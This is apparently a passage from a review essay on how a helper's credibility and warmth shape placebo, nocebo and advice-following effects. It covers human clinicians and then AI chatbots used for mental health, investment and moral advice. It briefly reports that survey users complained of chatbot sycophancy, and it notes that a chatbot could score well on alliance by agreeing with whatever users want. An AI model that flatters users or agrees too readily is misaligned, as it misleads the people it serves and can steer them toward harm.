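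*A Qualitative Systematic Review of Effects of Provider Characteristics and Nonverbal Behavior* (Daniali and Flaten, 2019) covers 34 studies of how clinicians and experimenters affect pain, placebo responses and nocebo responses. High status generally helped. In one study, women tolerated more pain when a university professor tested them than when a graduate assistant did. None of the studies found that a high-status provider made a nocebo effect larger, but only one, the allergy experiment, tested whether a provider's status changed the effect of a harmful suggestion.

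Coldness, on the other hand, seems to do harm. Women with menstrual pain who met a cold, formal clinician were more anxious and expected the pain to last longer. *How to prevent, minimize, or extinguish nocebo effects in pain* also warns that a formal consultation without empathy can contribute to nocebo effects. *Possible alleviation of symptoms and side effects through clinicians' nocebo information* describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a consultation. Viewers felt better able to cope with particular side effects when the clinician explained nocebo effects with empathy, and less able when the clinician gave the same explanation without it. In these studies, the helper people had less reason to like made them feel worse, which is roughly the opposite of what the symmetry argument predicts.

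Schlintl and Schienle (2021), in *Information About the Optimism of a Placebo/Nocebo Provider and Placebo/Nocebo Side Effects*, varied the source and the suggestion separately. They posted 201 women bottles of sunflower oil labelled as herbal massage oil. Each bottle came with a leaflet describing one side effect that some users had noticed, either unpleasant itching or pleasant tingling. For some women, the leaflet named the maker as Dr Emilia Antonsini, a dedicated and very optimistic physician. For the others, it gave only a company name.

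Women warned about itching were more likely to report it (21%) than women who read about tingling (9%). On a nine-point intensity scale, the warning raised itching by 0.41 points when the leaflet named the physician and by 0.15 when it named only the company. The symmetry argument predicts a difference in this direction, but this one was small enough to be due to chance.

The leaflet also stressed the physician's optimism rather than her expertise, and readers may not have thought of her as the person warning them. Women who read about her were less likely to report any sensation, pleasant or unpleasant (40% against 55%). Schlintl and Schienle suggest that people may hesitate to report side effects to a named person. If so, a likeable source could lead people to complain less even when they are harmed just as much.

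Recent research on psychotherapy gives another reason to doubt that credibility strengthens expectations of both benefit and harm. *Distinct positive and negative dimensions of psychotherapy treatment expectations* asked 404 people who were in therapy, were waiting for it or had been in it before how much they expected it to help, make them worse or cause side effects. In all three groups, people who found therapy more credible expected more improvement (r = .40 to .57). Credibility was not significantly correlated with expected side effects in any group. It was significantly correlated with expected worsening only among former patients, and those who found therapy more credible expected less worsening (r = −.23).

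Fear of a treatment is therefore more than a lack of hope, and a high opinion of the treatment doesn't seem to increase that fear. But the survey asked what people expected from therapy in general. It didn't test what happens when a therapist they believe in tells them something harmful.

### When a trusted therapist does harm

Psychotherapy can harm people even when therapists do it properly. The same paper lists new symptoms, strained relationships and dependence on the therapist among the reported side effects. Randomised trials have also found that some well-meant programmes left people worse off.

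In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, researchers paired 506 boys and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would have a counsellor. The counsellors visited for about five years on average. When Joan McCord traced the boys some thirty years later, those who had been counselled had done worse on several measures, including repeat offending and signs of alcoholism, yet about two-thirds of them said the programme had helped. McCord later reported that the damage was concentrated among boys whose families had cooperated with the programme.

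We would expect this if a harmful treatment only hurts people who engage with it. But cooperative families also received more of the programme, including summer camps, where McCord suspected the boys learned bad behaviour from each other. A family could also cooperate with counsellors without thinking them competent.

In a 1997 British trial, Bisson and colleagues offered some burns patients a session of psychological debriefing, in which they talked through what had happened and how they felt about it. Thirteen months later, 26% of those who had the session had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of those who didn't. The debriefed patients had more severe burns, which may explain some of the difference. The trial suggests that a helper's treatment may do harm, but it didn't vary how credible the person running the session seemed, so it can't show whether the patients' trust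 made any harm worse.

### Can an expert make someone remember something that never happened?

In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists told clients that their symptoms were signs of childhood sexual abuse they had forgotten. The therapists used hypnosis, guided imagery and dream interpretation to look for the memories. Some clients came to remember abuse and later decided it had never happened, often after breaking with their families.

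Psychologists have since shown that suggestion can create false memories of childhood. In 1995, Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people short descriptions of four childhood events, all supposedly supplied by a relative. One of the events, being lost in a shopping centre, was false. In later interviews, six of the 24 still said they remembered it at least partly. Researchers disagree about how common such memories are. Scoboria and colleagues pooled eight similar studies in 2017 and counted false memories in about 30% of participants. Brewin and Andrews reviewed this kind of research in the same year and estimated that about 15% of participants formed full memories.

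Experiments on whether authoritative sources make people more suggestible support the symmetry argument. In 1987, Smith and Ellsworth showed students a film of a crime and then asked them questions, some of which contained false details. The misleading questions caused more errors when the students thought the questioner knew about the crime, but not when they thought the questioner knew nothing about it. In a 1980 study by Dodd and Bradshaw, false information about a car accident lost its influence when it came from someone with a stake in the case, though this result is about suspected motives rather than perceived competence.

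Giuliana Mazzoni, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues tested something closer to therapy in the late 1990s. A clinical psychologist interpreted students' dreams and told them that the dream, whatever it was about, was a sign of a distressing event in early childhood. The students had earlier said this event probably hadn't happened to them, but most became more confident that it had. Students who got no interpretation changed much less. The researchers didn't have someone without credentials give the same interpretation, so we don't know how much of the effect came from the psychologist's credentials.

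Recovered memories can also be true. In 1994, Linda Williams reported on interviews with 129 women whose childhood abuse had been recorded at the time. About 38% of them didn't mention it. Some may have chosen not to talk about it or been too young to remember it, but others had probably forgotten real abuse. In 2007, Geraerts and colleagues looked for outside evidence of abuse that people reported. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered the abuse and 37% of people who had recalled it unexpectedly outside therapy, but for none of the small group who had recovered the memory in therapy.

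A memory can be true even if no one else can corroborate it, but the contrast is hard to explain unless some of the memories recovered in therapy came from suggestion. The contrast doesn't show whether clients who trusted their therapists more were more likely to form memories this way.

### Symptoms, beliefs and decisions

It is plausible that credibility strengthens harmful suggestions about bodily symptoms as well as helpful ones, but the evidence is poor. Credible providers strengthened a helpful suggestion in the allergy experiment. No study has clearly shown that they strengthen a harmful one, though the studies are too small to rule it out. A provider's reassuring manner may offset some of the harm, but only if the patient knows the suggestion is bad news. If a doctor wrongly says that a dangerous dose is safe, her manner can't protect the patient by calming his fear, because he isn't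 afraid.

The argument is stronger when the harm comes through a false belief. If listeners can't tell whether a statement is true, the speaker's apparent knowledge gives them as much reason to accept a false statement as a true one. Apparent knowledge matters less when people can judge the content for themselves, as they apparently did in McNeill and Stoltenberg's counselling experiment.

People can believe an adviser and still check before they act. In a 1966 experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues, a stranger claiming to be a doctor telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told each to give a patient twice the maximum daily dose of an unfamiliar drug. The maximum was printed on the label, but 21 nurses set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them. When Rank and Jacobson ran a similar test in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues, only two of 18 were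 ready to give the overdose.

Nurses are under pressure to obey doctors, and neither experiment included a caller without medical authority, so the results don't show how much the title added to compliance. They do suggest that a credible source is most dangerous when the person receiving a bad instruction knows little about the subject and has nobody else to ask.

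## Do expectancy and alliance work the same way when the helper is an AI?

Some of these questions are easier to test with a chatbot than with a person, because researchers can keep the chatbot the same and change only what people hear about it beforehand. An actor who plays a doctor as warm or cold changes many small things at once.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind with 310 people. Participants spent about half an hour with a mental-health chatbot to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers told some of them that the chatbot cared about their well-being, some that it had malicious motives and would try to deceive them, and the rest that it had no motives. About half used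 a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, and the others used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

Zewe reports in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that 88% of people told that a GPT-3 chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told it had no motives, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative. The descriptions also changed how people rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7.

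| Rating | System | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | GPT-3 | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | GPT-3 | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Effective in giving mental-health advice | GPT-3 | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthy | ELIZA | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |
| Empathetic | ELIZA | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| Effective in giving mental-health advice | ELIZA | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

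All three ratings differed significantly between the groups for GPT-3, but none did for ELIZA. Compared with the neutral description, the hostile one lowered trust in the GPT-3 chatbot but barely changed opinions of its advice. The kind description raised opinions of the advice by nearly a point, although it described the chatbot's motives and not its ability. This is another case where warmth and perceived competence are hard to separate.

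Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that beliefs have more effect when the system is more sophisticated. That may be right, because it is easier to believe a chatbot cares if its replies make sense. But ELIZA's scores were so close to the bottom of the scale that a negative description could hardly lower them. Users also rated it above 6 out of 7 for being repetitive and for saying things that made no sense, flaws that would have been hard for a positive description to offset.

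The researchers also used software to score how positive or negative each message was. Among people who came to see the GPT-3 chatbot as manipulative, messages from both sides became more negative as the conversation went on. A language model builds each reply from the conversation so far, so a suspicious user can get a less friendly chatbot, which seems to justify the suspicion. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this a feedback loop.

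The evidence for a loop in the other direction is weaker. In the study's supplementary data, the chatbot's messages to people who saw it as caring became slightly more positive, but the trend was significant on only one of two scoring methods, and the users' own messages showed no trend. This analysis also sorted people by what they believed after the conversation, so some may have decided that the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation had gone badly.

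The researchers measured the tone of the messages and people's ratings of the chatbot and the task. They didn't measure whether anyone's mental health improved, and nobody had to decide whether to act on the advice. According to Zewe, the researchers warned that similar statements could make an AI seem more capable than it is and lead users to follow incorrect advice. Their results make this plausible, but they didn't test it.

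### When there is no AI at all

Pataranutaporn told ASU News, in *Friend or foe?*, that the medical placebo effect had inspired the study. Other researchers have used a closer equivalent of a sugar pill, telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to unscramble words and falsely told them that an AI would monitor their face and heart rate through a webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. In the second experiment, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it. They expected to solve about 24 with it and 21 without it. They solved about 24 in both cases (61.2% and 60.8%), but afterwards they still rated their performance higher with the AI.

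People who expected more help from the AI improved more with it (r = .28), which Kosch and colleagues treat as partial support for an effect of expectations on performance. But they randomised the order of the two conditions, not how strongly each person believed in the AI, so the correlation has the same weakness as those in therapy research.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, did find a change in performance. In their study, 64 people pressed a key to show which of two letters had flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, both with a sham AI switched on and with it off. With it on, they were slightly faster (604 milliseconds against 611) and slightly more accurate (90.1% against 89.4%). The accuracy gain amounts to one or two extra correct answers in 200. Participants estimated a gain of about 13 in 200, averaged over their estimates from before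 and after the task.

The researchers had told half of these people that the AI improved performance and reduced stress, and the other half that it worsened performance, raised stress and was unreliable. The negative description didn't remove the effect, and people who heard it still expected to do better with the AI on. As in the allergy cream experiment, a helpful expectation was easier to produce than a harmful one.

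Some of this optimism came from people not taking in the negative description. In an online follow-up, 90 people read it. Those who could continue without passing a comprehension test expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI. Those who had to pass the test expected only about three more, which was statistically indistinguishable from none, but they still thought they would be faster and do better overall with the AI.

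Belief also may not have caused the improvement. When the researchers revealed the trick, ten of the 64 people in the laboratory said they hadn't believed in the AI, and 27 said they'd had some doubts. People improved by about the same amount whatever they said. That is strange for a placebo effect, though people who have just learned of a trick may not want to admit that it fooled them.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, got a result closer to that of Kosch and colleagues. They gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and said that AI was improving its movements. On a scale from 1 to 7, expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6. The students' speed and accuracy didn't change, and neither did their ratings of how hard the task was. They didn't find the mouse reliably easier to use either, although in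 interviews several called it smoother or faster. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it would probably have missed one as small as Kloft's.

The most consistent result is therefore that people expect more when they think an AI is helping. They sometimes think they have done better, but any improvement in performance is tiny. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed what people thought of it but not how much they followed its advice.

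A false belief in their own abilities can also change how much risk people take. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) had 30 people play a game in which they turned over cards to win points but lost points for turning over the wrong one. The players wore electrodes on their heads. The researchers told them the device would sharpen their thinking with inaudible sounds, but it played none. Players who expected more from the device took more risks when they thought it was on.

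HIIT's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk taking* adds that the researchers presented the device as AI-controlled and rigged the game so that players almost never encountered a losing card. The extra risks players took therefore led to almost no losses. Outside the laboratory, someone who overestimates an AI's help might take on a task or decision they would otherwise have avoided, which makes any mistake more harmful.

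### Overselling a real AI

Sham systems can't show what happens when people overestimate a working AI. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six real language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first saw a web page about the model they would use. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a better model for another third, and described a worse one for the rest. Because the page gave scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, this study comes closer to varying perceived competence than the 2023 chatbot experiment did.

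Before using the model, people who had seen an inflated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 among those who had seen a deflated one. The gap was smaller, but still present, after they had used the model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description they had seen had no measurable effect on it.

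On the acronym task, people given an inflated description of the model handed in work about twice as close to the model's own wording as people given a deflated one. This looks like deference, but some of the difference may have come from the models themselves. Only a weaker model can be oversold, so people given the inflated description were using worse models on average.

Morabito and colleagues offer a good reason why beliefs had so little effect. When people write something with a language model, it produces a draft whether or not they trust it. But when they ask it for advice, they have to decide whether to accept the answer, and that decision determines whether they end up right or wrong. Beliefs that make no difference when people write an acronym with a model could therefore still make a large difference when they ask it how much medicine to take.

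### Can people form an alliance with a chatbot?

People can form a good alliance with a therapist they know only through writing. *Responsible Relations* (van Lotringen, Jeken and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies of therapy by email, chat or similar messages. Clients' average alliance score was 5.66 on a scale from 1 to 7, and eight of the ten studies that tested whether alliance correlated with outcome found a significant correlation. But these clients were writing to human therapists, and the review left out programs that people use alone.

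Users of automated programs also report an alliance. In *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, parents rated their alliance with a chatbot called Pat at about 4.1 on a five-point scale after four weeks and much the same after twelve. The paper compares this with 3.75 for the mental-health chatbot Wysa, 3.36 for a similar chatbot, Woebot, and roughly 3.8 in one study of human therapy. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review, reports a score of about 3.6 from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot that uses a language model.

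These numbers don't show that a chatbot is as good a partner as a therapist. They come from different people with different problems, and parents who disliked Pat may have stopped answering the questionnaires before week twelve. The questions may also mean something different when the helper is a program. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, users rated statements like "The chatbot and I were working towards mutually agreed upon goals". A therapist can refuse a goal she thinks will hurt the client, so her agreement suggests she thinks the goal is safe, but a chatbot could score just as well by going along with whatever the user wants.

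In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of people who use chatbots this way, 11% reported negative experiences. Their complaints included incorrect information and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. People who reported a stronger alliance used chatbots more often (a correlation of .26), but the survey can't show which came first.

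There is much less evidence on whether alliance with a chatbot leads to better results. Flückiger and colleagues found a link in internet-based therapy, but this doesn't settle the question because, as van Lotringen and colleagues point out, that category combined therapy by email, video and telephone. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) used data from a randomised trial of CanRelax, an automated app that had reduced distress in adults with cancer. It related users' alliance with the app to their later distress, so, as in human therapy, it remains unclear whether the improvement came first.

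One recent experiment measured people's intention to follow a chatbot's advice, which is closer to a follow rate. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Intention rose faster when the chatbot expressed empathy in a style based on clinical practice than when it expressed none or only general warmth. Most participants said they would prefer a less empathetic coach, so they may not have recognised what was influencing them. The experiment measured intentions rather than actual exercise, and it did not test harmful advice, since the coach was meant to give good advice.

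### What do the trials compare chatbots with?

People who feel better after using a therapy chatbot may have benefited from what it said, from the attention, or from believing they were getting help. The comparison group's activity determines which of these explanations a trial can rule out.

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 American students Flourish, an app with an AI chatbot, and put the rest on a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings (by a third of a standard deviation) and had improved more on measures of loneliness and belonging. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares.

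A waiting list accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as the ups and downs of a university term. It doesn't account for expectation, because students on the list know they aren't getting the app. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from feeling supported, or from students giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The Therabot trial also used a waiting list, so its results have the same problem.

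In the trial of Amanda, a chatbot that helps with relationship problems, the comparison group did a writing task. To make the two conditions more alike, the researchers also asked that group extra questions about the task, whose answers they didn't plan to analyse. This is a better test because both groups spend time on their problem and think they are doing something useful. But if people expect more from a new AI than from a writing exercise, expectation could still explain a difference between the groups.

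A trial has to vary both expectation and content to separate their effects. For example, half the participants could use a chatbot that delivers real therapy and half could use one that only makes pleasant conversation. Within each half, the researchers would tell some people that the program is a proven treatment and others that it is an untested prototype. They could then measure the effect of expectation by comparing people who used the same chatbot but heard different descriptions, and the effect of content by comparing people who heard the same description but used different chatbots. Morabito and colleagues used much the same design for office tasks and acronyms, but none of the three mental-health trials did.

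In an experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), relief from loneliness didn't depend on people thinking they had human company. Participants talked to a chatbot they knew was an AI, a chatbot presented as human, or a real person, while others watched YouTube or did nothing. Loneliness fell about as much after talking to either chatbot as after talking to a person, but it didn't fall after watching YouTube.

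Positive expectations don't explain the result well either, because people felt less lonely after talking to the AI than they had expected to. This is some of the better evidence that a chatbot can help more than people expect it to. But the groups were small, with 54 people talking to the openly identified AI and 32 to the disguised one, and feeling less lonely after a conversation is a much smaller change than recovering from depression.

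### The same reply, from a person or a machine

Other experiments change only the stated author of a supportive message. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. People rated the same AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. Even when a message was attributed to a human, people who suspected the writer had used AI felt less supported.

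AI-written replies have an advantage that partly makes up for this. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard* that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard if they believed an AI had written the message. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that when the researchers labelled both kinds of message truthfully, the two effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard.

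Many people still want a human helper. *The AI empathy paradox*, on Michael Inzlicht's website, summarises four studies by Wenger and colleagues in which participants chose to receive a human's response 57% to 62% of the time, although they rated the AI's responses as more empathetic. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, some users of a stress-management chatbot objected more to the helper being a chatbot than to anything it had said. One wrote that "the fact that it was a chatbot made it annoying". Another user knew that the message was automated and still found it kind.

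The label may matter less when people do the talking. *Third-party evaluators* also describes a study in which people talked about their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited about equally whether they thought they were talking to a person or a machine. Putting a problem into words may help regardless of who or what is listening.

These experiments measured how people felt about support, and Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for messages that shared feelings or expressed care. People may doubt that a machine cares about them but still believe it knows about medicine, so Ruth could find the chatbot less comforting than a friend and still take the tablets.

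## Do people who think an AI is capable follow more of its wrong advice?

The most direct way to test whether belief in an AI's competence makes its errors more harmful is to compare how often people follow its wrong advice when they think it is capable and when they don't. Few researchers have made exactly this comparison, but psychologists have made similar ones with human speakers since Hovland and Weiss's antihistamine experiment.

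### What does an expert source add?

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) explains that because advice is often hard to judge on its merits, people tend to infer its quality from the quality of the adviser, which is easier to observe. Expertise sways people who can't or won't think hard about a message. According to *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, it may also lead people who do weigh the arguments to read them more favourably.

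*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 sets of results from 4,502 people who received a message from either a credible or a non-credible source. Immediately afterwards, the credible sources had persuaded people more, by an average of 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations depending on the statistical model. With a gap of 0.35, a random person from the credible-source group would be more persuaded than a random person from the other group about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if the source made no difference. After an average of about two weeks, the gap had fallen to 0.21 or 0.23.

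The effect was much larger among people who knew little about the subject and had no opinion on it (d = 0.75, or about 70 times in 100). Among people who knew fairly little but already had an opinion, it was 0.33. Kumkale and colleagues argue that people prefer to rely on their own views and knowledge and the content of the message, and use the speaker's reputation when they have none of these. People often ask chatbots about things they know little about, so many users may be in the group that reputation influences most. The effect in that group faded over time, from 0.75 to 0.35, but the fading doesn't protect someone who acts on the advice the same day.

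These figures probably overstate how much differences in opinion about a chatbot could change its influence. The meta-analysis left out studies whose participants saw no difference in credibility between the two sources, and some of the non-credible sources were as distrusted as *Pravda* was in 1951. The difference in credibility is much smaller between a chatbot rated excellent by one person and the same chatbot rated fairly good by another.

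The effect also looks smaller online. Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing of health information*, found that experts were only slightly more persuasive than ordinary users (g = 0.20, which can be read like d). The studies varied widely, and many measured how credible people found a post rather than whether it changed their minds.

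One experiment in their review, by Sharon and colleagues, suggests that credentials may increase trust in good advice more than in bad advice. In it, 694 Americans saw answers about vaccination on a question-and-answer website. They trusted health professionals more than parents or ordinary users, but the gap was bigger when the writer supported vaccination than when the writer opposed it. If people acted in the same way, expertise would raise the follow rate more on right advice than on wrong advice, which would improve discrimination. But most people already have opinions about vaccination, so they can recognise an expert who departs from the mainstream view. They may be unable to do that with an unfamiliar drug.

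People also judge a speaker by what the speaker has just said. In *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, 29 people rated the credibility of characters in short stories. Describing a character as an expert raised the ratings (d = 0.79), but having the character say something plausible raised them more (d = 1.22). A convincing answer from a chatbot could therefore lead someone both to accept the answer and to think the chatbot is capable, even if their opinion of the chatbot didn't affect whether they accepted the answer.

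### Wrong answers attributed to ChatGPT

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) measured both people's opinions of an AI's abilities and how often they took its advice. In the study, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia or Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw a second answer and could change their own. The second answer was supposedly from ChatGPT but actually came from people who had answered the questions earlier. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants were on their own (62.7%).

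Participants also rated, from 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, memory and planning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

The advice contradicted participants' first answers on 38.6% of questions, and they switched answers in 58.3% of those cases. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, statistically indistinguishable from their accuracy before the advice.

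Colombatto and colleagues didn't report separate follow rates for right and wrong advice, but we can estimate them. With only two possible answers, one side must be right whenever the participant and the adviser disagree. Since the two were almost equally accurate overall, the advice was right in about half of the disagreements, or 19.2% of all questions, and wrong in the other 19.4%. Participants switched on 22.5% of all questions (0.583 × 0.386), and their accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. If f_r and f_w are the follow rates on right and wrong advice when the two disagreed, then

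0.192 · f_r + 0.194 · f_w = 0.225

0.192 · f_r − 0.194 · f_w = 0.004

Solving these gives an f_r of about 0.60 and an f_w of about 0.57. These estimates are rough because they apply average rates to everyone and assume that nobody changed an answer the adviser agreed with. But they suggest that participants followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice.

People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent followed more of its advice. Each extra point on the intelligence scale went with 0.31 percentage points more switching to its answer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46). Someone who rated it 25 points higher, about one standard deviation, would switch about 8 percentage points more often. Each participant disagreed with the adviser on about 15 of the 40 questions, so this comes to roughly one extra switch. If people with a high opinion of ChatGPT were no better than others at spotting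 its mistakes, that switch was about as likely to replace a right answer as a wrong one.

People who believed more strongly that ChatGPT had feelings tended to follow its advice less. The coefficient for these ratings of experience was −1.04 (−2.04 to −0.04), more than three times the size of the coefficient for intelligence, but the model also included an interaction between the two ratings. Unless the researchers first centred the ratings on their averages, −1.04 applies only to someone who thinks ChatGPT has no intelligence at all, and the effect for a typical participant would be smaller.

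Participants who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were, if anything, slightly less likely to follow its advice (r = −0.10), although they reported trusting it more in general (r = 0.25). From a questionnaire alone, researchers could therefore have concluded that believing a chatbot is conscious makes people rely on it. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that believing a chatbot has emotions might matter more for advice on relationships or mental health than for questions about population.

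### Why the correlation doesn't settle the cause

People might think more highly of an adviser because they followed its advice, rather than the other way round. Colombatto and colleagues partly addressed this by having about half of the participants rate ChatGPT before the quiz and the rest afterwards. The average intelligence ratings were similar (58 and 60), so the quiz probably didn't change the average much. But the average could stay the same if people who followed the advice raised their ratings and people who rejected it lowered theirs.

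Other differences between people could affect both their ratings and their switching. Someone who is bad at geography has good reason to switch, and may also be more impressed by a system that seems to know the answers. People who often used digital assistants such as Siri took more advice, so familiarity with technology may matter. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days, and found that changes in how competent it seemed depended more on repeated use than on personalisation.

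The results do rule out the possibility that participants who got better advice by chance could have both rated ChatGPT more highly and followed it more as a result. The accuracy of the advice people got was unrelated to how intelligent they thought ChatGPT was (r = 0.05). To find out whether the belief itself makes people follow advice, researchers have to change the belief and keep the advice the same.

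### Changing what people think of the adviser

The simplest way to test this is to tell people how accurate the adviser is. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) did so before chatbots based on language models were in common use. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. Those who were told the model was more accurate agreed with it and switched to its predictions more often. The effect shrank, but didn't disappear, once people had seen how well the model did.

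This is good evidence that believing an AI is competent can cause people to take more of its advice. It doesn't directly show that they followed more wrong advice, because the measures of agreement and switching counted right and wrong predictions together. But people can't tell from an overall accuracy figure which predictions are wrong, so there is little reason to think that the additional predictions they accepted were all right.

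In *Who Is the Expert?* (2021), Hou and Jung varied only the descriptions of a human adviser and an algorithm. People favoured the algorithm with one pair of descriptions and the human with another, and perceived competence statistically accounted for the difference. These experiments also concern advice in general, because they measured which adviser had more influence, not whether people could spot errors in the advice.

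In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) gave people a supposed AI assistant secretly operated by a human. People who had heard it compared to something less competent, such as a toddler, liked it better after using it than people who had heard it compared to a trained professional. But when choosing which system to try, people preferred those that sounded more competent. The study didn't measure whether people followed bad advice, but it suggests that believing an AI is competent may do more to attract people to it than to keep them satisfied with it.

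Gaube and colleagues (2021) looked at wrong advice separately in *Do as AI say*. They showed 265 physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told the physicians that some of it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whichever source they thought it came from. Both were plausible sources of a diagnosis, however, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if physicians thought the adviser was incompetent.

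There is less evidence of this kind for language models. Morabito and colleagues changed people's opinions of real models with inflated or deflated descriptions, but the tasks were creative and the models weren't giving advice that could be right or wrong.

### When people prefer a human but follow the AI

Several experiments have found that people's opinions of an adviser do not match how much its advice influences them. Kappes and colleagues (2026) ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Most preferred human advice, but AI advice influenced them just as much. A poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) seems to describe an earlier stage of this work. Participants were asked which adviser they preferred and received advice from an AI or a human over 26 or 32 rounds of an investment game with money at stake.

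People may prefer a human for reasons other than competence, such as having someone to blame if the investment fails. So the result is stronger evidence that stated preferences predict reliance poorly than that perceived competence has no effect. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found a similar mismatch among 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still tended to shift their judgments towards the AI's advice.

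The same thing happens when the advice is unethical. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) cites a survey in which only 8% of people said they would trust mortgage advice from an AI, about the same as the 9% who would trust a horoscope for investment advice. In the paper's own experiment, people followed advice that encouraged dishonesty but not advice that encouraged honesty, whether an AI or a human had written it. The behavior the advice allowed seems to have mattered more than who wrote it.

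At least one study did find that the source makes a difference. Dew (2024), in *Do consumers trust AI-generated advice?*, describes research by Gertjan Verdickt and Francesco Stradi on how investors respond to analysts' forecasts. Investors moved their own expectations towards the forecasts, but moved them less when the analysts had used AI, apparently because they thought less of those forecasts.

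In an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, a chatbot's clearly wrong advice changed many people's choices. According to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), 3,700 people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points.

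The chatbot influenced people as much when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice. That should have reduced trust in its motives, though not necessarily in its competence. Human advisers who were paid to persuade were less effective, perhaps because people thought the AI knew more about funds. But the AI and the humans also wrote different messages, and the AI's may have been more persuasive.

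### Can a bad reputation make good-looking advice less persuasive?

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, avoided that problem by giving people the same text under different conditions. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read about everyday dilemmas. In one, someone had agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then found that it could sell for $300 online. Participants read advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous choice, then rated on a 100-point scale what the person should do. GPT-4o, a language model, had written all the advice, but half of the participants thought a philosopher with a PhD had written it.

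People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI (58 versus 51 out of 100), but the philosopher's advice had no detectably greater influence on their answers. The study was too small to show that the two were equally persuasive, because its margin of error includes differences of more than 10 points.

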